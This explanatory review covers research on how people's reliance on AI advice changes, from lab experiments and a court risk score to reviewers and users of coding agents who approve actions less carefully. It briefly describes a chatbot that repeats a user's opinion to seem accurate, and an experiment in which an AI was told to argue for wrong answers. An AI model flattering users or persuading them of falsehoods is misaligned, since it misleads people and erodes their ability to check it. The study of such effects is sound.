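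Another change is to allow for differences between people. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which a combination of distinct decision strategies described a population better than a single average process. Li and colleagues had suggested adapting their model to different types of decision-maker.

### When the advice gets worse and then recovers

A constant-step learner should notice when an AI gets worse and regain confidence when it improves, but someone who has stopped looking at its advice can do neither. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) of Paderborn University had 131 people classify 216 images with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The AI was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy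 then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

In the procedure as described, participants received feedback only on practice trials with the shapes, before the advice began. They therefore had to notice the decline from their own knowledge of the images, so the experiment tests discernment more than learning from outcomes.

The participants had classified the same images alone one to ten days earlier. When the AI's advice differed from their earlier answer, they adopted it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong. (One of the paper's tables reverses these columns, but the overall acceptance rates are possible only this way round.) Some of these changes may not be due to the AI, since people may answer differently on a second attempt.

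Peters and Scharlau measured performance by d′, which is 0 for someone who can't tell the two categories apart and rises as they get better at it. Participants scored 0.95 on average in the session without advice. With advice they scored about 2.0 before the decline, between 1.3 and 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. An AI that is right 90% of the time on both categories would score about 2.6. One that is right 60% of the time, the average during the decline, would score about 0.5. So participants did worse than the AI when it was accurate, but much better during the decline than they would have by copying it.

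The period of poor advice had no visible lasting effect on participants' performance. Their own ratings of how much they used the advice also returned to the initial level, so there is no sign that a run of errors led them to abandon the AI, as it can in the models with selective feedback. The effect on trust is less clear, because trust rose after the decline in quality according to the paper's abstract but fell according to its results section. The experiment also tested an instruction to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice, which did not improve performance.

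### Numerical advice over three sessions

*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, each with three sessions, in which people estimated companies' credit ratings. The AI was built for this task and outperformed its users. In *The Confidence Equation*, a Journal of Management Studies summary for general readers, the researchers explain that participants went through 30 rounds in which they made an estimate, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. Participants also received feedback on their accuracy and the AI's.

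Over the sessions, participants became more accurate and relied more on the advice. Their first estimates, made before they saw the AI's, also moved closer to it. The models that treat a person's own judgement as fixed leave out this shift. The shift also makes the weight on advice harder to interpret. Suppose the AI rates a company at 80. In the first session, a participant guesses 40 and revises to 60. In the third, she guesses 60 and revises to 70. Her weight on the advice is 0.5 both times, but her final answer is 20 points from the AI's in the first session and 10 points from it in the third.

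The best weight on the AI's estimate changes too. It was 0.8 when the error variances were 4 for the person and 1 for the AI, and the errors were independent. If the person's first estimate already lies halfway between their old estimate and the AI's, the best remaining weight is only 0.6, which keeps the AI's total influence at 0.8. A participant could therefore appear to rely on the AI less even though their total reliance hasn't changed.

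When the AI's estimate was further from their own, participants moved their estimates further toward it but covered a smaller fraction of the distance. The rule that corrects the weight after each error uses the same weight for all distances, so it doesn't capture this pattern. Giving less weight to a distant estimate can be reasonable, since a very large disagreement may mean that the AI is wrong about that company.

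Even after three sessions, participants did not defer completely to the AI, and most gave a final answer between their own estimate and the AI's. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to one's first estimate. In-between answers alone don't show anchoring, because the average of two estimates is often more accurate than either one. But participants who moved further towards the AI's estimate made smaller errors, which suggests that many participants moved too little.

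### What a few dozen rounds can reveal

The table compares four of the experiments. The numbers for Srinivasan and Thomason refer to the part without added explanations.

| Experiment | People | Advised decisions each | AI accuracy | Main unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 240 | 30, in three tasks of 10 | 30%, 60% and 90% | Stated beliefs, including individual paths |
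| Srinivasan and Thomason | 80 | 30 | 71% or 64% | Disagreements pooled by level of trust |
| Li and colleagues | 245 | 20 | 75% | Group acceptance rates and individual choices |
| Peters and Scharlau | 131 | 216 | 90%, falling to 45%, then 90% | Individual performance and average trust |

Experiments of this length can show which way reliance is moving and how fast, but they provide little evidence about where it will stop. Suppose the average reliance rate rises from 50% to 60% over 30 rounds, and the remaining distance to its limit shrinks by a constant fraction each round. Reliance could be approaching a limit of 65% quickly or a limit of 100% slowly. Over those 30 rounds, the two curves never differ by much more than one percentage point. If 240 people each make one yes-or-no choice per round, chance alone typically moves the average by about three points, so the data would fit both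 limits equally well.

A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in individuals. If 20 people start out never following the AI, and after each round one of them switches permanently to always following it, the average rises steadily by five percentage points per round. A gradual learning rule would fit that curve very well, although nobody learned gradually. Li and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. A rival model with an explicit formula for trust sometimes predicted the group's acceptance rate as well as theirs did, but it was significantly worse at predicting what individuals did.

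Individual reliance is hard to track because it can be measured only when the person and the AI disagree. A participant who is right 67% of the time and an AI that is right 71% of the time should disagree on about 13 of 30 two-option questions. If her true reliance rate is 50%, an estimate from 13 disagreements has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The difference between the first and second halves of the session has a standard error of about 28 points, so only a very large change in her reliance would stand out.

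Researchers need much less data to tell whether an average of 50% comes from people near the middle or at the extremes. Across people, the number of times they follow the AI in ten disagreements has a standard deviation of 1.6 if everyone follows it at random half the time, and 5 if half of them always follow it and half never do. Researchers could distinguish these cases with data from a single session if they published how often each participant followed the AI, alongside the average.

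## Experiments in which the right answer stays hidden

Someone who asks a chatbot how to settle a quarrel with a colleague may never find out whether its answer was right. The results of advice about diet or savings can take years to appear, and by then many other things will have affected them. Without outcome feedback, a person can't count the AI's successes and errors and can only notice whether it agreed with her.

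### What agreement can reveal

Suppose the doctor never gets a pathology report, even after a biopsy. In the running example, she is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%, and their errors are independent. They agree in 62% of cases, because both are right in 56% and both are wrong in 6%.

If she were right in 80% of cases and the AI in 70%, they would also agree 62% of the time. She should always follow the AI in one situation and never in the other, but she can't tell from the agreement rate alone which of them is right more often.

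Many other pairs of accuracies give the same rate. If her accuracy is h, the AI's is p and their errors are independent, the agreement rate a satisfies

2a − 1 = (2h − 1)(2p − 1).

At 62% agreement, the left side is 0.24. This fits accuracies of 70% and 80%, but also 74% and 75%, or 62% and 100%.

If she knew that her own accuracy was 70%, she could solve the equation and find that the AI's was 80%. But this works only if their errors are independent. If the errors may be correlated, 62% agreement is compatible with any AI accuracy from 32% to 92%. In 100 cases, she gets 30 wrong. At 92% accuracy, the AI gets all 30 of those right but gets 8 wrong that she gets right. At 32%, it gets the same 30 wrong, plus 38 that she gets right.

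A colleague's opinion could help. The doctor could then measure how often each pair among herself, the AI and the colleague agrees, and work out all three accuracies from those three rates if their errors were independent and each did better than guessing. But a colleague with the same training will probably miss some of the same lesions as the doctor.

Human and AI errors are also not independent in real data. In the experiment behind *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people judged from photographs whether strangers were over 21. They were right 61.8% of the time on their own, the AI was right 76.3% of the time, and the two agreed on 62.5% of judgements. Independent errors would have produced only 56% agreement. A participant who knew her own accuracy and assumed independence would have calculated from the agreement rate that the AI was right 103% of the time, which is impossible.

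### Conversations with an AI that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can tell good advice from bad without being told the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as which way a helium balloon moves in an accelerating car. They then discussed five of these questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

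The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer, so the reliance rate is the share of participants who switched to its answer.

Participants also couldn't judge the AI's accuracy by how often it agreed with them, because in every group it agreed in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two. The AI that was always right supported two correct answers and opposed two wrong ones, while the AI that was always wrong did the reverse.

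In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students followed the same procedure without learning any answers. The table shows how many adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation, about a question they had felt unsure of.

| AI's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
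| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the groups diverged over successive conversations. Between the first and fourth conversations, the share of disagreements in which participants adopted the AI's answer rose from 80% to 95% if the AI was always right. It fell from 77% to 54% if the AI was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if the AI was always wrong. Without feedback, the share did not change systematically in any group.

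Even with feedback, participants relied heavily on the AI that was always wrong. With only two options, someone sure that an adviser was always wrong could get every answer right by choosing the opposite. After four errors in a row, participants had little reason to adopt the AI's fifth answer, though it could still have been right. The 61% figure partly reflects how unsure participants were about the last question, since the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

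In the second experiment, nearly everyone adopted the AI's answer, which left little room for a better record to raise reliance further. To address this, Jones and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

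With feedback, 67% of people gave up their correct answer if the AI had always been right before, and 21% did so if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison included about 100 people, so the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. People without feedback may still have deferred slightly more to the AI with the better record, but the result rules out anything like the 46-point difference seen with feedback.

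Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating the AI's answer, with no conversation. They switched much less often, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% switched if the AI had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the corresponding figures were 19% and 16%.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they learn about errors, rather than gaining it through good experience. A fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave every participant feedback, fits this description. Participants adopted the AI's answer in 83% of disagreements in the first round. By the last round, they did so in 55% of disagreements if the AI had been right half the time and 90% if it had been right every time. In the latter case, the planned test found no statistically significant change.

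These results come from five short conversations in a single session, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The AI was also trying to persuade them of falsehoods. An AI that unintentionally gives wrong answers might argue for them less skilfully, or express doubts that would warn the user.

### A hundred and sixty faces

The experiment with photographs gave people far more time to learn. Each of 377 American adults judged 160 faces. For each face, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether the AI rated "over 21" or "under 21" as more likely, and could then revise their estimate. They never learned anyone's true age. A bonus encouraged them to report their beliefs truthfully.

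Participants hardly changed an extreme belief when the AI confirmed it. Those who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21, and heard the AI agree, changed their estimate by an average of 0.8 percentage points. They changed an extreme belief much more when the AI contradicted it. Participants who had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised it by an average of 29.2 points after hearing "over 21", from about 3% to 32%. Those who had put it at 90% or more lowered it by an average of 20.0 points after hearing "under 21", from about 98% to 78%. Participants whose first estimate was within ten points of 50% changed it by only about 8 points when the AI contradicted them.

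Bayes' rule predicts the opposite pattern. The AI recommended "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so this recommendation should multiply the odds that a person is over 21 by about 2.75. Someone who treated the AI's evidence as independent of her own would raise an estimate of 2.5% to only 6.6%, but an estimate of 50% to 73%.

The researchers found that a simple rule described the average responses better. After hearing "over 21", a person whose belief is already above 68% leaves it alone. Otherwise she moves part of the way towards 68%:

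new belief = 0.59 × first belief + 0.41 × 68%.

Under this rule, someone who starts at 3% ends at about 30% and still thinks the person is probably under 21. The advice reverses her judgement only if she started above about 37%. The largest changes in belief may therefore leave decisions the same, while small changes near 50% can reverse them. The rule describes averages better than individuals, since participants left their figure unchanged in 78.6% of all rounds.

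Their judgements improved from 61.8% correct before the advice to 66.2% after it. Adopting the AI's answer every time would have raised accuracy to 76.3%. Following the AI in about 30% of disagreements, chosen at random, would have produced the same improvement as they actually achieved.

The researchers found no sign of learning in the group as a whole. Neither first nor final judgements became clearly more accurate over the session, and participants responded to advice in much the same way in the first 80 rounds as in the last 80. The researchers had told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, overall and for each age group, and these participants revised their beliefs in nearly the same way as the others. If the uninformed participants had been gradually learning how accurate the AI was, they would probably have started out differently from the informed group and become more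 like it.

Learning about the AI also couldn't explain why people moved so far from extreme beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is completely certain stays certain whatever an imperfect adviser recommends, no matter how good she has come to think the adviser is.

The researchers found little evidence that people lose faith in the AI after it makes what looks to them like an obvious mistake. In 3,122 cases, the AI contradicted an extreme belief and the participant hardly changed it. Participants revised their belief in only 10.7% of the rounds that followed these cases, compared with 22.0% of other rounds. But most of these cases came from people who seldom revise their beliefs. After the researchers allowed for differences between participants, rounds and first beliefs, the drop was less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

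Average reliance stayed flat, but some people may have come to rely on the AI more and others less. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy only once, after the last round, so we don't know what the uninformed group believed at the start. The informed group's estimates averaged 68% and the uninformed group's 67%, both below the AI's actual accuracy.

Without feedback, average reliance showed little lasting change in either the conversations or the photograph task, but its level differed greatly between the two. Students who felt unsure adopted a chatbot's answer about 90% of the time, while people judging faces behaved as if they followed a brief recommendation in less than a third of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. When people learn little from experience, their starting level of reliance matters more, and that level depends on how the AI presents its advice and how sure people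 are of their own answer.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Other researchers had found that people do adjust to an adviser without feedback, by using agreement as a clue. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) propose that people learn how good an adviser is from whether the advice matches their own first opinion, and that they give each match or mismatch more weight if they were confident in that opinion. They call this the "agreement-in-confidence" hypothesis.

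Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomised experiments on how people rely on machine-learning models. When participants had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. The effect of this agreement changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy, and it also depended on how confident they felt when they and the model disagreed.

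The habit is sensible if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. With independent errors, the agreement rate is

a = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)p,

so it rises with the AI's accuracy as long as the doctor is right more than half the time. How steeply it rises depends on how good she is. The table compares an AI that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. The last column shows about how many cases she would need, on average, to become 95% sure that she had the better one, if she began undecided and knew her own accuracy.

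| Doctor's accuracy on these cases | Agreement with 80% AI | Agreement with 60% AI | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 59% | 41 |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 230 |
| 55% | 53% | 51% | 3,700 |

With full outcome feedback, she needed about 32 cases. Agreement is therefore almost as informative as the truth on cases where she is nearly always right, but almost uninformative where she is little better than guessing.

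The conversations in the study by Jones and colleagues fall at the bottom end of this range. Participants were wrong on 45% of the questions they answered with at least 90% confidence. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two confident answers that were right and two that were wrong, so agreement carried no information. Jones and colleagues suggest this may be why their participants failed where Pescetelli and Yeung's succeeded. Their experiments show that people can't distinguish advisers well when agreement is uninformative, but they don't show that people would fail when their confidence is a better guide to whether they are right.

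### Where reliance goes if agreement counts as success

Suppose the doctor treats agreement as a success for the AI and disagreement as a failure. She sees every recommendation and adjusts her reliance x by the earlier rule that gives successes and failures equal weight, with step size γ. The average change per case is

γ[a(1 − x) − (1 − a)x] = γ(a − x).

This is zero when x equals a, positive when x is below a, and negative when x is above a. Reliance therefore settles around the agreement rate, wherever it starts, and which answer is correct has no direct effect on it. With the AI from the running example, reliance settles at 62%, close to the 63% it reached when she learned who was right in each disagreement. Her accuracy is again about 76%.

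She does worse with an AI that shares her blind spots. The table compares three AIs over 100 cases. The "echoing" AI repeats most of her errors, and the "corrected" AI is the same program after its developers fixed ten of those errors.

| | Running example | Echoing AI | Corrected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 62 | 62 |
| Only AI right | 24 | 3 | 13 |
| Only doctor right | 14 | 8 | 8 |
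| Both wrong | 6 | 27 | 17 |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| Agreement, and long-run reliance | 62% | 89% | 79% |

She relies most on the echoing AI, the only one of the three that is less accurate than she is. At 89% reliance, she is right in between 65% and 66% of cases, but she would be right in 70% if she ignored it. The correction makes the AI more accurate than she is, yet her reliance on it falls by ten points. Each time the AI corrects one of her errors, it disagrees with her on a case where they used to agree. An improvement increases her reliance only if the AI stops making an error on a case she already gets right.

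If she relied on the AI more each time it agreed with her and made no change when it disagreed, her reliance could only rise. It would approach 100% with any AI that kept agreeing with her from time to time, whatever its accuracy.

A chatbot can agree with a user more often without knowing anything about the question. If the user states her opinion first and the chatbot repeats it, they always agree, but she learns nothing about the right answer. Agreement can also rise because the user learns to think like the AI, as participants did in the credit-rating experiments by Lee, Cho and colleagues. Those participants received feedback and became more accurate, but a user without feedback might take growing agreement as proof that the AI is accurate, even if she has only learned to make the same mistakes.

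The photograph experiment gives this rule little support, at least in its simplest form. Participants agreed with the AI 62.5% of the time, so reliance should have risen towards that level over 160 rounds. Judging from the accuracy figures, reliance was closer to 30%, and participants did not become more responsive to the advice. People may instead compare agreement with what they expected. Someone who expected an AI to agree with her on about six faces in ten would have no reason to change her opinion of it. Lu and Yin's experiments are better evidence that agreement affects reliance, because they tested this directly, but they don't show that reliance settles at the agreement rate.

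### What people notice without feedback

People notice some signs of bad advice in the advice itself. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, participants adopted the AI's answer in 88% of first-round disagreements when it argued for the truth and in 54% when it argued for a falsehood. The AI had no track record yet, so the difference must have come from the question or the conversation.

This advantage for true answers was larger when participants were more confident. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimated it at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. A confident person who is right often has reasons she can use to counter a false argument. The advantage also disappeared when participants saw only a one-line message. A program that displays only "biopsy" or "no biopsy" gives its user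 no reasoning to test.

Noticing a false argument did not make participants more sceptical of the AI later. In the second experiment, those with the AI that was always wrong resisted it more often during the first four conversations, then adopted its answer as often as everyone else in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. They also had little knowledge relevant to the last question. That can't be the whole explanation, because a bad record made no clear difference in the third experiment either, where participants had been almost certain of the right answer.

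Participants' opinions of the AI partly reflected its record. After the second experiment, they rated how often it had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 when the AI had always been right, and 4.0 both when it had always been wrong and when it had been right half the time. Some participants may have rated the AI as less accurate because they remembered rejecting its answers.

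Numerical advice offers more clues to an adviser's quality than a choice between two options, where a wild guess and a near miss look the same. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, published in 2000, in which people estimated the dates of historical events and adjusted to an adviser's quality without feedback. Someone who doesn't know exactly when the US constitution was signed can still tell that 1450 is a bad guess. They can also tell that an adviser who gives a very wide range of dates is unsure.

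The images in Peters and Scharlau's experiment had only two possible labels, but participants could judge them well enough to outperform the AI when its accuracy fell. They could reject bad advice case by case without first forming an accurate opinion of the AI. The students who discussed physics puzzles with a chatbot had answered only 49% of the questions correctly on their own, so they had much less knowledge to check its answers against.

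## Reliance over months and years of real use

Laboratory sessions end after a few dozen decisions, but courts and software companies have records of how people responded to the same kind of advice over months or years. In these records, judges came to rely less on a risk score, while programmers accepted more of what AI agents produced. However, the records rarely include what people would have decided without the advice, and the users, tasks and AI all changed over time.

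### Judges and a risk score

In July 2002, courts across the US state of Virginia began using a simple checklist to predict whether a person convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence will offend again. The checklist gives points for factors such as age and earlier convictions. If the total is below a cutoff, a box is ticked on the judge's cover sheet to recommend "diversion", a lighter sentence such as probation. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

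Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined how judges used the risk score from its 1998 pilot until 2017. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later.

This share includes people whom the judges would have diverted anyway. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were very similar but got no recommendation. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

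Compliance can therefore be much higher than reliance. For example, if judges would have diverted 40 of every 100 defendants near the cutoff without the score, and divert 46 with it, they comply with the recommendation in 46% of cases. But the recommendation changes their decision in only 6 of the 60 cases where they would not otherwise have diverted the defendant, a reliance rate of 10%. The true rate may have been even lower, because judges also seem to have become harsher towards defendants without a recommendation, which widens the gap at the cutoff.

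That gap was largest in the first two years. It had narrowed by the next period, and in most later periods it was not clearly different from zero. So the recommendation lost most of its influence, though judges still diverted more than a third of low-risk defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest either that novelty and training drew attention to the score at first, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful. Judges could have learned little about its accuracy from outcomes. They may hear if someone they released commits another crime, but they can't see what a person in prison would have done if free. Even among defendants who avoided jail, the 10% with the highest scores were only about 14 percentage points more likely to be convicted of a new felony within three years than the 10% with the lowest. A judge would need to follow many cases to notice such a difference.

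It is also unclear whether the judges ended up under-relying on the score. They were more lenient towards defendants under 23 than towards older defendants with the same score, although young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to a long tradition of treating the young as less culpable. A judge who shares that view can reasonably overrule an accurate prediction.

Judges also differed from one another in ways the average does not show. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." The yearly figures cover all cases rather than a fixed group of judges, so retirements and new appointments may explain part of the decline.

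### Reviewers of code written by AI

Programmers who want to change a shared program usually submit a "pull request", which another person reviews before the change takes effect. Coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands, now submit pull requests too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, over about seven months in 2025.

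The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The table compares the first and last tenths of the reviews, ordered by the reviewer's experience.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

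Between the first and second halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The approval rate was still rising in the last tenth.

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern, with reviewers checking less carefully after many good experiences. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' requests had not become shorter either. The more a reviewer's approval rate rose, the more their comments tended to decrease.

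Better code could produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good requests and 10% of bad ones. If the share of good requests rose from 25% to 33.5%, her approval rate would rise from 30% to 36.8%, even though she checked just as carefully. The developers of all four agents in the main comparison updated them during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

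The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't settle the question because it includes the time a request spent waiting before anyone looked at it. Reviewers may also have had feedback mainly on the code they approved. They could discover faults in that code later, but code they rejected would not normally go into use.

### Users who let an agent act without asking

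*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed with experience. By default, the agent used to ask users to approve each action, but they could turn these requests off. Among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

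More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic attributes the increase to users switching from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a user who turns off approval requests may be overruling the agent as often as before, but later in the process. Users can often test the code straight away, so they get faster feedback than judges do.

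The rise in automatic approval may not show how a typical person changes. Even someone who signed up on the first possible day would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared in February 2026. The figures for new users therefore include everyone, while those for 750 sessions include only very heavy users, who may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start.

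Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through without reading, though it adds that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands were safe, a user who checked every one perfectly would have the same approval rate. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

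The approval rate also leaves out the users who trust the agent most, because they have turned off the approval requests. As more users do this, the rate among those who remain could fall without anyone becoming stricter.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. How often they did this was not associated with how carefully they reviewed code in general, so the same person may rely heavily on an agent's choice of commands while checking its code line by line. The survey took place only once and can't show whether either habit is becoming more common.

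### Students who tried ChatGPT

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a much shorter field study, *Do Students Rely on AI?*, which gives some idea of who stops using an AI. They replaced university students' human study partners with ChatGPT for half an hour during a quiz in autumn 2023. They analysed 315 conversations from 182 students, with each conversation about one question. Students followed the AI's advice in about 52% of them. This is not a reliance rate, because many students may have had no answer of their own before they asked.

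The quizzes had about three questions on average, but 87 students consulted ChatGPT on only one. By the paper's count, 58 of them (67%) got that question wrong. The other students got the question wrong in 54% of their conversations. This fits the hot stove effect. But teaching assistants graded the answers, so students may not have known their answers were wrong when they stopped using ChatGPT. Weaker students may also have been more likely both to fail and to stop, and others may have felt they needed no help.

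The students followed ChatGPT's advice 45% of the time if they used it only once, and 54% of the time if they used it more than once. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance. But if people who rely less on an AI are also more likely to stop using it, average reliance will rise among those who remain.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Suppose 80 people start using an AI. Half are hopeful and follow it in 80% of disagreements, and half are sceptical and follow it in 20%. Nobody changes how often they follow it, but every two months half of the remaining sceptics stop using it.

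| | Hopeful users | Sceptical users | Average reliance of remaining users | Average if leavers count as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| After 2 months | 40 | 20 | 60% | 45% |
| After 4 months | 40 | 10 | 68% | 43% |
| After 6 months | 40 | 5 | 73% | 41% |

The average among remaining users looks like a learning curve levelling off towards 80%, although nobody has learned anything. If we count users who left as never following the AI, the average for the original group falls instead.

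Comparing each person's earlier and later behaviour would remove the false increase in this example. It wouldn't help if people left because their own reliance had fallen, since only those who had stayed satisfied would remain in the study. Yu and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but their 400 reviewers were only 16% of the 2,494 in the full dataset. Their sample would have excluded a reviewer who stopped trusting the agents after five pull requests and ignored the rest.

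People who struggle with an AI are probably more likely to stop using it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. When a session ran into trouble, people who seemed to be novices at the task abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An abandoned session was one that failed and produced no code, so these users may have come back later. But if novices also stop using the product more often, its remaining users will increasingly be people it works well for.

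New users can push an average the other way. In Anthropic's earlier study, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because the group of users became larger and more varied, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

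### New versions and different tasks

The models predict where reliance settles if the AI stays the same, but companies replace their AIs every few months. The doctor who reacts equally to successes and errors settles around 60% reliance on an AI that is right 80% of the time. If an update raises the AI's accuracy to 90%, the new level is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%.

Her reliance starts to rise again, although she responds to each outcome exactly as before. She can follow such changes because she adjusts in constant steps, but a researcher who saw only her choices might conclude that her reliance had never settled. Her reliance would also rise if she lost some of her own skill.

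Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the longer stretches of work, because the increase was smooth and did not jump when a new model came out. This is weak evidence if users take weeks to discover what a new model can do, because their combined behaviour would then change smoothly even if the model improved overnight. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may sensibly have intervened less because the tool had improved.

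Virginia's risk score is unusual because it changed very little for more than a decade. The state raised the cutoff slightly in 2004 and revised the score in 2013. So the recommendation's fading influence in the early years is better evidence about reliance on an unchanging adviser than any of the figures for coding agents.

A change in a product's default settings can make usage data from before and after the change impossible to compare. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans use an automated check instead of asking the user for approval, unless the user has chosen otherwise. A user who ran the agent without approving each action before that date had chosen to do so, but one who does so afterwards may just have kept the default.

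Users also change what they ask an AI to do. In Anthropic's later study, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing faulty code fell from 33% to 19% over seven months, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Suppose people accept the result without checking in 20% of sessions that fix code, 60% of those for writing and analysis, and 40% of the rest. The overall rate would rise from about 35% to 40%, even though people treated each kind of task as before. Researchers could check for this effect by giving the same users a few standard tasks at regular intervals and recording the users' answers before they see the AI's.
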